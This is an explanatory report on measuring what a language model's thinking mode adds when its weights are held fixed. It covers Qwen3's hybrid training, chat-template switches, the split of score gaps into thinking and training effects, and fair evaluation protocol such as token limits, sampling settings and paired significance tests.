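# Comparing thinking and non-thinking modes of the same language model

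## Thinking modes and the question they help to answer

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Some of these models can either answer a question straight away or first work through the problem at length in writing. Both modes use the same weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine what the model writes. Researchers run the same model in both modes to learn what the written reasoning contributes.

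Researchers compare two modes of the same model because comparing a reasoning model with a separate chat model gives ambiguous results. A model marketed as a reasoning model usually beats an ordinary chat model at mathematics, programming and other multi-step tasks. But its weights differ because it was trained differently, and it also writes far more before it answers, from a few hundred to tens of thousands of extra tokens according to OpenAI's developer documentation. Early in 2025, for example, a user of Alibaba's Qwen models who wanted long reasoning had to switch from Qwen2.5, a family of chat models, to QwQ, a separate reasoning model. If QwQ scored higher on a mathematics test, the score wouldn't show whether its training had made it better at mathematics, the extra tokens had given it room to work, or both.

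A checkpoint is one saved set of a model's weights. Developers first pretrain a model on general text, and all training after that is post-training: supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), preference tuning (favouring answers that judges prefer) and reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that score well). A model learns mostly in post-training to write a reasoning trace, which is the text between an opening and a closing think tag that comes before the final answer. A hybrid reasoning model uses one set of weights for both a thinking mode, in which it writes a trace first, and a non-thinking mode, in which the prompt tells it to answer without one.

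Kim, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HYPERTHINK*, put the difference in a compact notation. Let $q$ be the question, $c$ the trace, $r$ the response, and $p_\theta$ the probabilities that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to possible texts. In thinking mode the model samples a trace and then a response that depends on it:

$$c \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid q), \qquad r \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c, q)$$

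In non-thinking mode it samples the response directly:

$$r \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid q)$$

The same $\theta$ appears in every expression. The notation is simplified, since a real prompt also includes a signal of which mode the user wants, which the model reads as part of its input. A response without $c$ can still involve reasoning because, as Kim and colleagues note, $r$ can still contain a step-by-step solution. This report calls that visible reasoning in non-thinking mode.

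A fixed-weight comparison runs one checkpoint in both modes. It measures the thinking effect, which is the change in an outcome when thinking is turned on and the weights stay the same. A cross-model comparison uses two differently trained checkpoints. If both run in the same mode, the difference is a training effect. If they run in different modes, as Qwen2.5 and QwQ do, the difference combines the training and thinking effects. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) is a clean example of the fixed-weight design. Senthil Kumar ran five Qwen3 models in each mode on 541 prompts with checkable instructions, such as a ban on commas, and changed only the signal that sets the mode. He removed any thinking trace before scoring, so the scores reflect only the final answers.

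### How one set of weights acquires two modes

The Qwen Team, which made the Qwen3 models used in that experiment, has explained in some detail how it produced the two modes. The Qwen3 family consists of eight models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, and anyone can download the weights. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of post-training for the two flagships, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B.

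The first two stages train the model to reason. The team fine-tuned the pretrained model on a small set of long worked solutions to problems with verifiable answers, with most of the solutions coming from QwQ-32B. They then applied reinforcement learning on 3,995 further problems whose answers a program could check. Over 170 training steps, the larger flagship's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 70.1 to 85.1.

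In the third stage, thinking mode fusion, the team fine-tuned the reasoning model from the second stage on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning traces. To produce the examples with traces, the model attempted the first-stage problems again, and the team kept the outputs that passed their filter. They used the model's own outputs so that further fine-tuning would not undo the gains from reinforcement learning. For the examples without traces, the team curated answers across programming, mathematics, creative writing, role-play, translation and other tasks. Each of these examples still contained an empty think block, an opening and a closing think tag with nothing between them, which kept the response format the same in both modes and became a cue to answer immediately. A fourth stage, reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, included rewards for obeying the mode switch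 and using the tags properly.

The six smaller models learned both modes from the flagships. The team first trained them to imitate outputs that the flagships had produced in both modes. Then each small model generated its own responses in one mode or the other, while training moved its token probabilities closer to those of a flagship. This took about a tenth of the computing time of the full four-stage process.

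Qwen3's non-thinking mode can't stand in for a model without reasoning training, because the flagships went through two stages of such training before the team taught them to answer directly. The team also trained the two modes on different examples, so their final answers may differ in style for reasons unrelated to whether a trace came first. A fixed-weight comparison on Qwen3 therefore shows only what thinking mode adds to a model already trained to reason, not what reasoning adds to language models in general.

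### The two prompts

Before a model sees a conversation, a program called a chat template turns it into one string of text with markers for who is speaking. In Qwen3's template a setting named `enable_thinking` selects the mode. It is on by default, as NVIDIA's *Qwen3 8B Instruct* page records. Cho (2025) looked up the line in the template file that handles the other case, and found that it simply adds an empty think block after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Set side by side, the prompts are these:

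| Text, in order | Thinking mode | Non-thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| The user's part | Opening marker, question, closing marker | Identical |
| Start of the assistant's part | Opening marker | Identical |
| End of the prompt | Nothing further | Opening think tag, blank line, closing think tag, blank line |
| What the model writes next | Opening think tag, trace, closing think tag, answer | Answer |

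The inputs for the two modes differ only by two tags and some line breaks. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) gives the same rendering and notes that Qwen3 was trained to respond directly after the empty think block. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* contrasts this with earlier reasoning models, which had the opening think tag built into every generation.

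### Kinds of switch

A template setting like this one is the most convenient switch for an experiment because it doesn't change the user's message. Qwen3 also accepts commands in the message. The Qwen Team trained it on questions that end in `/think` or `/no_think`, and on longer conversations with several such commands, where the model had to follow the latest one. These commands are convenient in a chat window, but in an experiment they make the text of the question slightly different between the two conditions.

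Token budgets allow settings between on and off. For Qwen3, the software stops the trace at a chosen length and inserts a sentence saying that time is short and the model must answer now. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the team never explicitly trained the model to answer from an unfinished trace; the ability emerged from fusion. A budget can also be necessary to make a model stop. In the evaluations for the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the thinking variants of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B sometimes never wrote a closing think tag and kept reasoning until they filled their context window, the maximum text a model can handle. The evaluators therefore imposed a cap of 32,000 tokens, a figure they call arbitrary.

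A limited thinking budget can have different effects from full thinking, not just smaller ones. *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark in which teams of model-driven agents with unequal information must deal with a bomb, tested Qwen-3.8-Flash on 216 episodes per setting. Teams succeeded in 20.4% of episodes with thinking off, 30.6% with thinking capped at 4,096 tokens, and 59.7% with no cap. Compared with thinking off, capped thinking reduced timeouts from 75 to 41, but wrong actions rose slightly, from 97 to 109.

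Effort levels are looser still, because the developer asks for "low" or "high" and the model decides how many tokens to spend. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes the company's levels as relative guidelines, not guarantees about tokens. A level's name can also mislead. According to a table on DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* page, a request for low effort from V4 Pro runs at high effort, with a note that this would change in August 2026.

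The last method needs no cooperation from the model's maker. A researcher who controls the prompt can give an empty think block to a reasoning model that never learned a non-thinking mode. Kim and colleagues credit Ma and colleagues (2025) with showing that existing reasoning models can often skip their trace this way and still offer a good tradeoff between accuracy and speed. But such a prompt may be unlike anything in the model's training, so a lower score could result from either the missing trace or the unfamiliar prompt.

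The prompt can affect accuracy even when the model writes no reasoning trace. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), which tested open models on questions about images and video, included two conditions without a trace. One inserted an empty thought into the thinking prompt, and the other used the official off setting. The two prompts are identical for the Qwen3.5 models, but for Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma the thinking prompt has an extra line or flag. For those models, accuracy was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower with the empty thought than with the official setting, a gap as large as some of the thinking effects that researchers hope to measure.

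### From the first hybrids to adaptive thinking

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first hybrid from a leading laboratory, in February 2025, and Qwen3 followed in April. DeepSeek-V3.1, released in August, is a single model that changes mode with its chat template, according to NVIDIA's *deepseek-v3.1* page. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 followed in November. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* page lists it as the first OpenAI reasoning model to accept an effort of "none", which is also its default. Some families, such as Olmo 3, instead have separately trained Instruct and Think models.

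Since then, the makers of the largest models have been reducing users' control over thinking. Google replaced token budgets with levels when it introduced Gemini 3, also in November 2025. Anthropic switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides for each request whether to think and how deeply. According to Anthropic's *Thinking* page, Claude Opus 4.7 and all the Claude 5 models reject manually set budgets.

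### Which models still have an off switch

Most of the answer for the closed models of late 2026 is in their makers' documentation. The entries for Google are based on its documentation as of September.

| Maker | Thinking can go off | Thinking stays on in some form |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5 (at high effort or below), Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 |
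| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.1 Pro (lowest level "low"); 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash (lowest level "minimal") |
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash, V4 Pro | None listed |

OpenAI describes its split across its guide to reasoning and *Using GPT-6*. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fits neither column because it does not support the ordinary off setting but does support one that removes thinking before the answer and keeps short progress updates between tool uses. Google's "minimal" setting is not off. Google Cloud's *Thinking* page describes it as close as possible to a budget of zero, and warns that even a true zero on Gemini 2.5 Flash may leave reasoning-style text in the output.

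The strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI are all in the right-hand column, and outsiders cannot run a strict fixed-weight comparison on them. They can compare low effort with high, but Anthropic's effort setting controls how much work goes into the whole response, including the answer, so changing it affects more than the trace. Under adaptive thinking, Claude may also skip the trace on a simple request, so the "on" condition can include answers without one. Researchers cannot read the raw trace either. Anthropic returns at most a summary, and OpenAI hides the text but reports how many reasoning tokens each response used.

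The evidence for open-weight models is patchier, and some of it is second-hand. Tinfoil, a hosting provider, lists Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 as always reasoning. Sources on Qwen3.8 conflict. Interfaze's copy of the model card for the largest version includes the advice that thinking "should not be turned off", and Hugging Face users report in *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates* that the official template gives an error when a developer tries to turn it off. But *S1Arena-MM* has results for Qwen3.8-27B with thinking off, and T-Systems, another host, offers "none" as a setting for the same model. Both may have used their own templates. Anyone with the weights can do that or add an empty think block, whatever the maker advises, but if the model was never trained with an empty block, the result is open to the same doubt as results from any other forced block.

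## Separating the effect of the weights from the effect of the mode

Let $A(w, m)$ be the score that a checkpoint with weights $w$ gets in mode $m$, where $m = 0$ is non-thinking mode and $m = 1$ is thinking mode. The score can be accuracy on a mathematics test or anything else measurable in both modes. *HRBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of choosing between modes, uses a similar notation, with the mode as a control parameter on a fixed model. Its definition also covers token budgets, so $m$ could take more than two values, but this section needs only two.

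Take a chat model with weights $w_0$ and a reasoning model with weights $w_1$. Two checkpoints and two modes give four scores:

| | Non-thinking | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | $A(w_0, 0)$ | $A(w_0, 1)$ |
| Reasoning model | $A(w_1, 0)$ | $A(w_1, 1)$ |

The thinking effect $T$ is a difference within a row, and the training effect $R$ is a difference within a column:

$$T(w) = A(w, 1) - A(w, 0), \qquad R(m) = A(w_1, m) - A(w_0, m)$$

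Thinking may help one checkpoint more than the other. The difference is the interaction:

$$I = T(w_1) - T(w_0) = R(1) - R(0)$$

If thinking adds the same number of points to both checkpoints, $I$ is zero.

A headline comparison of a chat model with a thinking model runs diagonally, from the top left of the table to the bottom right. Call that total gap $G$. Adding and subtracting $A(w_1, 0)$ splits it into two effects:

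$$G = A(w_1, 1) - A(w_0, 0) = \underbrace{A(w_1, 1) - A(w_1, 0)}_{T(w_1)} + \underbrace{A(w_1, 0) - A(w_0, 0)}_{R(0)}$$

This holds for any four numbers. But a route through the other corner, $A(w_0, 1)$, is just as valid:

$$G = T(w_0) + R(1)$$

The interaction $I$ counts as part of the thinking effect in the version where the weights change first, and as part of the training effect in the version where the mode changes first.

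### How much the path can matter

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, ran an experiment that fills all four cells. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on roughly equal numbers of examples with and without reasoning traces, using 20,000 examples for one version and 140,000 for another. These are the two versions' scores on AIME24, the 2024 edition of the competition:

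| | Non-thinking | Thinking | Thinking effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 examples | 7.00 | 18.33 | 11.33 |
| 140,000 examples | 5.00 | 36.00 | 31.00 |
| Training effect | −2.00 | 17.67 | Interaction: 19.67 |

The total gap is 29.00 points. If the extra training is counted first, it contributes −2.00 points and thinking contributes 31.00. If thinking is counted first, it contributes 11.33 points and the extra training contributes 17.67. AIME24 has 30 problems, so the 2-point drop may be noise, but the interaction is 19.67 points, almost ten times as large. The extra training did little for direct answers but greatly improved answers that followed a trace. Averaging the two orders would attribute about 21 points to thinking, but neither checkpoint showed a gain of that size.

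Statisticians meet the same problem when they ask how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates proteins and then attacks a disease jointly with them. Neither would work alone, so the cure cannot be divided uniquely between them. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) use a similar set of four outcomes to study further training, but replace the mode with a measure of internal activity.

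### A worked split of the Qwen scores

For most pairs of models, one of the four combinations of weights and mode is missing. Wang and colleagues, for example, compared Qwen3-8B, a hybrid, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode, so $A(w_0, 1)$ cannot be measured. The total difference can then be split only by changing the weights first and the mode second.

On AIME24, Qwen3-8B scored 63.33 in thinking mode and 24.00 in non-thinking mode, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 6.67. The gap of 56.66 points therefore splits like this:

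$$63.33 - 6.67 = (63.33 - 24.00) + (24.00 - 6.67) = 39.33 + 17.33$$

The same arithmetic applies to the other two tests, MATH500 (500 competition mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The second term appears in the table as a remainder because, for this pair of models, it includes more than the effect of post-training.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, thinking | Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Total gap | Thinking effect | Remainder | Thinking share |
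|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 63.33 | 24.00 | 6.67 | 56.66 | 39.33 | 17.33 | 69% |
| MATH500 | 92.82 | 82.90 | 59.94 | 32.88 | 9.92 | 22.96 | 30% |
| GPQA | 59.14 | 47.93 | 30.15 | 28.99 | 11.21 | 17.78 | 39% |

Thinking accounts for most of the gap on AIME24 and for well under half on the other tests. This difference is partly due to the maximum score of 100. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B already solved 82.90% of the problems without thinking, so thinking could add at most 17.10 points. It added 9.92, removing 58% of the errors, similar to the 52% it removed on AIME24. On GPQA, thinking removed only 22% of the errors, although the model had plenty of room to improve.

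The shares also depend on the baseline score. Elsewhere in the same paper, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 75.42 on MATH500 instead of 59.94. Using that score cuts the remainder from 22.96 points to 7.48 and raises the thinking share from 30% to 57%. The first version of the paper, by Wang and colleagues, has a second set of baseline scores for all three tests: 74.96 on MATH500, 13.33 on AIME24 and 31.01 on GPQA. With those scores, thinking would account for 79% of the AIME24 gap, and its share of the GPQA gap would hardly change.

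Qwen's developers measured 77.6 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH500, so the higher baseline looks more representative. On GPQA's Diamond subset, they reported 62.0 for Qwen3-8B with thinking, 39.3 without it and 36.4 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These scores give a different split, with thinking accounting for 89% of the gap between the highest and lowest. The two teams' results may differ because they used different questions, prompts or sampling settings. A share calculated from a single run is a rough figure, and only the AIME24 share is similar across all these sets of scores, at around 70% or higher.

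### Why the remainder is not a clean training effect

The remainder doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because the two checkpoints started from different pretrained models. Qwen3-8B's base model scored 60.80 on MATH, the larger collection that MATH500 comes from, and Qwen2.5-7B's scored 49.80. On GPQA, the base models scored 44.44 and 36.36. These gaps don't carry over exactly to the finished models, but they are large enough to account for a good part of the remainder. The Olmo 3 Instruct and Think models avoid this problem because they share a pretrained base.

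Post-training also covers more than reasoning. Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned from different examples of ordinary conversation, instruction following and other chat skills, so the remainder includes the effects of those differences too.

Visible reasoning in non-thinking mode blurs the line between the terms from the other side. The prompt in Wang and colleagues' worked example asks for step-by-step reasoning even when thinking is off, and Qwen3-8B's non-thinking answers on AIME24 averaged 4,062 tokens, against 1,729 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Suppose Qwen3-8B would score $S$ if it wrote no reasoning anywhere. The full benefit of written reasoning would then be

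$$A(w_1, 1) - S = T(w_1) + \big(A(w_1, 0) - S\big)$$

The thinking effect excludes the last bracket, which is counted in the remainder. If the visible reasoning helps, $T(w_1)$ underestimates the contribution of reasoning at answer time.

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues removed the difference in pretraining by fine-tuning three copies of Qwen2.5-7B's base model on 80,000 examples each. One copy was trained only on examples with traces, one only on direct answers, and the third, a hybrid, on a mixture. On MATH500 the direct-answer model scored 53.10, while the hybrid scored 77.42 in non-thinking mode and 86.12 in thinking mode. The 33.02-point gap between the direct-answer model and the hybrid in thinking mode consists of a thinking effect of 8.70 points and a training effect of 24.32.

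Here the second term does come from the fine-tuning data, and it is still by far the larger. But the hybrid's non-thinking answers were about seven times as long as the direct-answer model's, so much of the "training effect" may be visible reasoning that the hybrid learned from the traces. The model trained only on traces scored 86.66, almost the same as the hybrid in thinking mode, which suggests that adding direct answers to the mixture barely lowered the score. The AIME24 results from this experiment can't reliably separate the two effects, because the paper's first version reports a non-thinking score of 23.33 for the hybrid, the current version reports 5, and which effect is larger depends on which score is used.

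For some outcomes, the difference in weights may account for nearly all of the gap between reasoning models and their chat counterparts. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) found that separately trained reasoning models scored 1.9 to 2.7 points below their chat counterparts on a conversational quality it calls warm restraint. It also compared 11 models with thinking on and off, leaving their weights unchanged. With thinking on, none got significantly worse and three got significantly better, with an average change of +0.17 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to +0.57).

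### What the thinking effect contains

The thinking effect is better isolated than the remainder, but it still combines several mechanisms. Turning thinking on changes the tokens that signal the mode, gives the model more computation before it answers, adds the content of a trace to its context, and can change how it writes the final answer.

In Qwen3, an empty think block of four tokens signals non-thinking mode. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, isolated its effect by holding the rest of the text fixed. They took responses that Qwen3 models had written to 90 AIME problems in non-thinking mode and ran the models on them twice, once with the empty block in the prompt and once without it. The models' internal activations and next-token probabilities differed between the two runs, so the block changes the model's state even when there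 is no thinking trace. The experiment doesn't measure how much this change alone affects accuracy, because the models were processing finished responses rather than solving problems.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, came closer to a full breakdown, using factual questions that mostly need recall and no chain of deductions. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking off and on, and added two conditions in which thinking was on but a meaningless text replaced the trace. One used the phrase "Let me think." a single time. The other repeated it until it was as long as the original trace. Writing $A$ with a label for each condition, the thinking effect becomes

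$$A_{\text{trace}} - A_{\text{off}} = (A_{\text{phrase}} - A_{\text{off}}) + (A_{\text{filler}} - A_{\text{phrase}}) + (A_{\text{trace}} - A_{\text{filler}})$$

The first bracket measures the effect of changing the mode, including any advantage thinking mode has because the model saw more of it in training. The second measures the effect of extra length without content, and the last the effect of the trace's content.

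The long filler consistently beat the single phrase, so length alone helped. Compared with thinking off, the long filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, two sets of 1,000 questions. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit increased with filler length up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined, and no amount of filler matched a real trace.

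The content of the traces accounted for the rest of the benefit. Gekhman and colleagues extracted a short list of facts from each trace, removed statements that gave away the answer, and supplied the list with thinking off. The model recovered most of the benefit of thinking. Because the right facts can provide much of the benefit without the thinking signal or a long trace, the three brackets depend on the order of the changes, just as $T$ and $R$ do. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested content more directly by inserting hints into traces to steer models away from something they included in over 99% of their normal answers. With the hints in place, the Qwen models included it less than 15% of the time.

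Extra tokens can also help in non-thinking mode. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave the reasoning model Kimi K2.5 an empty think block and put filler, such as dots or a counting sequence, between the question and the answer. Accuracy rose from 39% to 48% on sums of two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and from 31% to 46% on systems of equations.

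It is harder to say that computation alone produced these gains, because inserted tokens also change the positions of later tokens and the pattern of attention, as *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out. Filler may also be a poor substitute for the computation in a real trace. Brauer and colleagues examined the internals of DeepSeek V3 as it solved equations over filler dots, and found the intermediate values spread across the dots in the order the model would form them in a single step. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down.

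Changes in the final answer can enter through any of the three brackets. A model that has already worked through a problem in its trace may write a short summary, while the same model in non-thinking mode has to fit its working into the answer. Such differences in form can affect scores. For example, Zhu and colleagues graded the last boxed expression in each response and counted a response without one as wrong, so a mode that boxed its answers more reliably would score higher even if its mathematics were no better. When the task tests form, such as obeying a ban on commas, the researcher is mostly measuring how the model writes its answer.

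### Why the result belongs to one training history

The thinking effect is $T(w_1)$, so even with the weights held fixed, it depends on how training shaped both the model's traces and its direct answers.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the effect of thinking varied with both the amount of training data and the starting model. Going from 20,000 to 140,000 examples nearly tripled the effect on AIME24. In the first version of their paper, they also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B's base model on the 80,000-example mixture. On MATH500, this hybrid scored 42.76 without thinking and 72.18 with it, a gain of 29.42 points, while the Qwen hybrid trained on the same data gained 8.70. Neither gain measures the value of reasoning for language models in general. Part of the difference between them may arise because the Qwen hybrid already gave long answers without thinking, which left less for a reasoning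 trace to add. Among the three finished models that Gekhman and colleagues tested, the less capable ones gained proportionally more from thinking on factual recall.

Prompting a chat model to think step by step may not be the same treatment as built-in thinking, so it may not fill the model's missing cell, $A(w_0, 1)$. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared models with built-in thinking to models that reasoned only when prompted. Built-in thinking consistently made stored facts more available and recall more robust. Prompting gave GPT-4.1 modest gains in both, but in Gemma 3 it improved availability and reduced robustness, as if the model were mainly producing more varied answers. The paper presents this evidence as suggestive, because the model families also differ in size, data and post-training.

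What training teaches may also depend on the method. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tried to reproduce a thinking model's behaviour by using activation patterns to trigger reasoning steps in the base model, and a classifier taken from the thinking model to determine when to trigger them. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while imitating another model's traces changes the mechanisms themselves. If so, thinking may have a different kind of effect in Qwen3-8B, which learned both modes by imitating larger flagship models, than it has in those flagships.

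## How to run a fair comparison of the two modes

If the two runs differ in anything besides the mode, the measured effect of thinking includes the effect of that difference. Some of these differences change the score by tens of points.

### The prompt and the sampling settings

The protocol starts with checking the exact text the model receives. *Mid-Think* (2026) found that a small set of tokens largely drives hybrid thinking, so one misplaced tag could leave a run in the wrong mode. Printing a few finished prompts from each condition and comparing them line by line will catch most such mistakes.

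The wording of the question should match too. In the sample prompts from *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025), the thinking prompt includes an instruction to reason step by step, while the other includes an instruction to answer directly, so the comparison changes the instruction along with the mode. *HRBench* used the same user message for both of its baselines. For methods that let a model choose its own mode, it also classified each output, counting a trace of more than 100 tokens as thinking and one of fewer than 10 as non-thinking. In a plain on/off test, the same count would reveal a switch that had silently failed.

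Sampling settings control how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature zero, known as greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable one. Developers often recommend different settings for each mode. A researcher can isolate the effect of the mode by using the same settings for both, though this may put one at a disadvantage. Using each mode's recommended settings shows what users will get, but the measured difference then also reflects the change in sampling settings. Either choice is defensible if the researcher states it, and running both comparisons shows whether the choice changes the result.

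Sampling temperature can greatly affect the results. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with a limit of 256 tokens. On samples of 200 problems, non-thinking accuracy was 89.0% at temperature zero and 62.0% at 0.7, while thinking accuracy was 22.0% at zero and 5.0% at 0.7. Non-thinking answers were longer at the higher temperature, and only 55% finished within the limit, compared with 92% at zero, so the token limit probably caused part of the drop in non-thinking accuracy.

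### Token limits and missing answers

A token limit that is equal for both modes can still put thinking at a disadvantage, because a thinking response has to fit a trace and an answer into the same space. With 512 tokens on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, Nie and colleagues measured 93.1% for Qwen3-8B without thinking and 56.9% with it. Nearly all the non-thinking responses finished, but only 37.4% of the thinking responses did. Let $F(b)$ be the share of thinking responses that finish within $b$ tokens, $\alpha_c$ the accuracy of those responses, and $\alpha_t$ the accuracy of the ones that the limit cuts off. Then

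$$A_{\text{think}}(b) = F(b)\,\alpha_c + \big(1 - F(b)\big)\,\alpha_t$$

At 512 tokens this is $0.374 \times 99.0 + 0.626 \times 31.8 = 56.9$. Scoring only the finished responses would reverse the conclusion, putting thinking ahead 99.0% to about 93%, but it would also give thinking mode an easier test, because short traces tend to belong to easy problems.

Cut-off responses can be right 31.8% of the time because the scoring program, when it found no marked final answer, took the last number anywhere in the output, even from the middle of a trace. Without this fallback, thinking accuracy at 512 tokens falls below 6%. The fallback also matters in non-thinking mode, where only 0.6% of responses at 256 tokens had a marked final answer.

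To avoid extracting an answer from the reasoning trace, evaluators usually delete everything up to the closing think tag and apply the same extraction rule to the remaining text in both modes. If the closing tag never appears, the response has no answer, even if the trace contains a number. That number shows how far the model had got, which is what experiments that deliberately cut traces short are meant to measure.

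Even when the token limit is generous, a fair comparison needs a count of the responses that reach it. *HRBench* allowed 32,768 tokens, but the smallest model it tested, Qwen3.5-2B, averaged 26,600 in thinking mode, so the limit probably cut off many responses. The larger Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, was 35.9% with thinking off and 21.6% with it on. The published averages aren't enough to tell whether thinking made the model worse at programming or the limit cut off many of its responses.

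Some responses go missing for other reasons, such as a timeout or a server error. In *GIM*, a benchmark from Meta, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) found that between 0% and about 13% of attempts came back empty, depending on the model and its thinking level. The rate was high for some of the highest thinking levels. They treated these attempts as missing instead of wrong, which changed the order of two levels for GPT 5.4. Going from "high" to "extra high" lowered the raw average from 0.620 to 0.616 but raised the estimated ability from 1.21 to 1.23. The uncertainty on each estimate is about 0.05, so neither order is certain.

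It is reasonable to exclude responses lost to server errors. But a model that thinks until it runs out of context has failed the problem, and excluding that response inflates thinking mode's score. Researchers can report the score both with failures counted as wrong and with failures excluded. The same applies to safety tests, where the share of usable answers may also differ between modes.

### Repeated runs

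Greedy decoding doesn't guarantee that a second run will match the first. Nie and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B without thinking on MATH-500 with the same settings on two kinds of graphics processor, and it scored 64.4% on one and 68.4% on the other. They attribute such gaps to rounding in the processors' arithmetic. Both modes should therefore run on the same hardware and software. If sampling is random, each mode should also run with several seeds, which are the numbers that start the random choices.

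Running more seeds reduces sampling noise but not the noise from the choice of problems. One year's AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. For a model that scores around 50%, the standard error from the choice of problems can be as large as 9 points, however many times the model attempts each one.

### Comparing the modes item by item

Because both modes answer the same problems, researchers can compare the two results on each one. Here are two invented tests of 100 problems, with the same average scores:

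| Number of problems | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both modes | 70 | 55 |
| Right only with thinking | 0 | 15 |
| Right only without thinking | 0 | 15 |
| Wrong in both modes | 30 | 15 |
| **Accuracy in each mode** | **70%** | **70%** |

In Test A, switching modes changed no results. In Test B, results differed between the modes on 30 problems, but the average scores don't show these differences. Thinking may not have caused all 30, since two runs in the same mode also disagree. If a second non-thinking run with a new seed changed 20 results, only the excess of 10 would be evidence that the mode had an effect.

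A bootstrap interval measures how uncertain the average difference is. To compute it, the researcher subtracts the non-thinking score from the thinking score on each problem, draws 100 problems at random with replacement, and averages their differences. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. The interval runs from about −11 to +11 points for Test B and has zero width for Test A. A calculation that ignored the pairing would give about ±13 points for both tests. If each mode ran with several seeds, the researcher should average over the seeds for each problem before resampling, because counting five runs of 100 problems as 500 problems makes the interval too narrow.

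McNemar's test uses only the problems whose result changed. Suppose $b$ problems are right only with thinking and $c$ only without it. If the modes were equally accurate on average, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the real one:

$$p = \min\left(1,\; 2\sum_{i=\max(b,c)}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}\right)$$

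Test B's split of 15 to 15 gives $p = 1$ because the significance test is for a net gain, not the number of changes. A split of 17 to 13 would be a 4-point gain for thinking, but chance could easily produce it ($p \approx 0.58$).

Nie and colleagues used this test on Qwen3-32B. With 512 tokens and 120 problems, the two modes differed on 46 problems, and non-thinking mode solved all 46 ($p = 2.8 \times 10^{-14}$). With 1,024 tokens and 60 problems, they differed on 6, and non-thinking mode again solved them all ($p = 0.031$). With 2,048 tokens and 40 problems, both modes scored 92.5% and each solved one problem that the other missed, which is far too little evidence to call the modes equal.

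Their other experiments include a real case where similar averages hid many differences on individual problems. On MATH-500, a vote among five non-thinking answers from Qwen3-8B scored 76.6%. A method that used a reasoning trace on the harder problems, and a separate step to extract the answer, scored 78.8%. On 51 of the 500 problems, only the second method was correct, and on another 40, only the vote was correct ($p = 0.29$).

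### Unequal computation

Thinking mode normally writes more, so an ordinary on/off comparison also compares two amounts of computation. Such a comparison can measure what a user gains by turning thinking on, but it can't show whether a thinking trace is a better use of the tokens than, say, several direct answers.

Kim and colleagues make both kinds of comparison. They run thinking mode without a restrictive budget, as an upper bound, and again with a budget close to the token use of the method they are testing. They also run the native non-thinking mode.

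A fair comparison matches the two modes by the number of tokens the model uses, rather than the number it is allowed. In *TimeStampEval* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash typically used 600 to 850 thinking tokens whether its budget was 1,000 or 20,000. Turning thinking off doesn't guarantee a short response. In *HRBench*, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 12,800 tokens per AIME 2025 problem without thinking and 23,100 with it. Marie (2026), in *Disable “Thinking,” Still Get Thousands of Tokens*, argues that comparing accuracy without reporting token counts is increasingly misleading. For tests of writing, researchers may need to match the length of the final answers instead.

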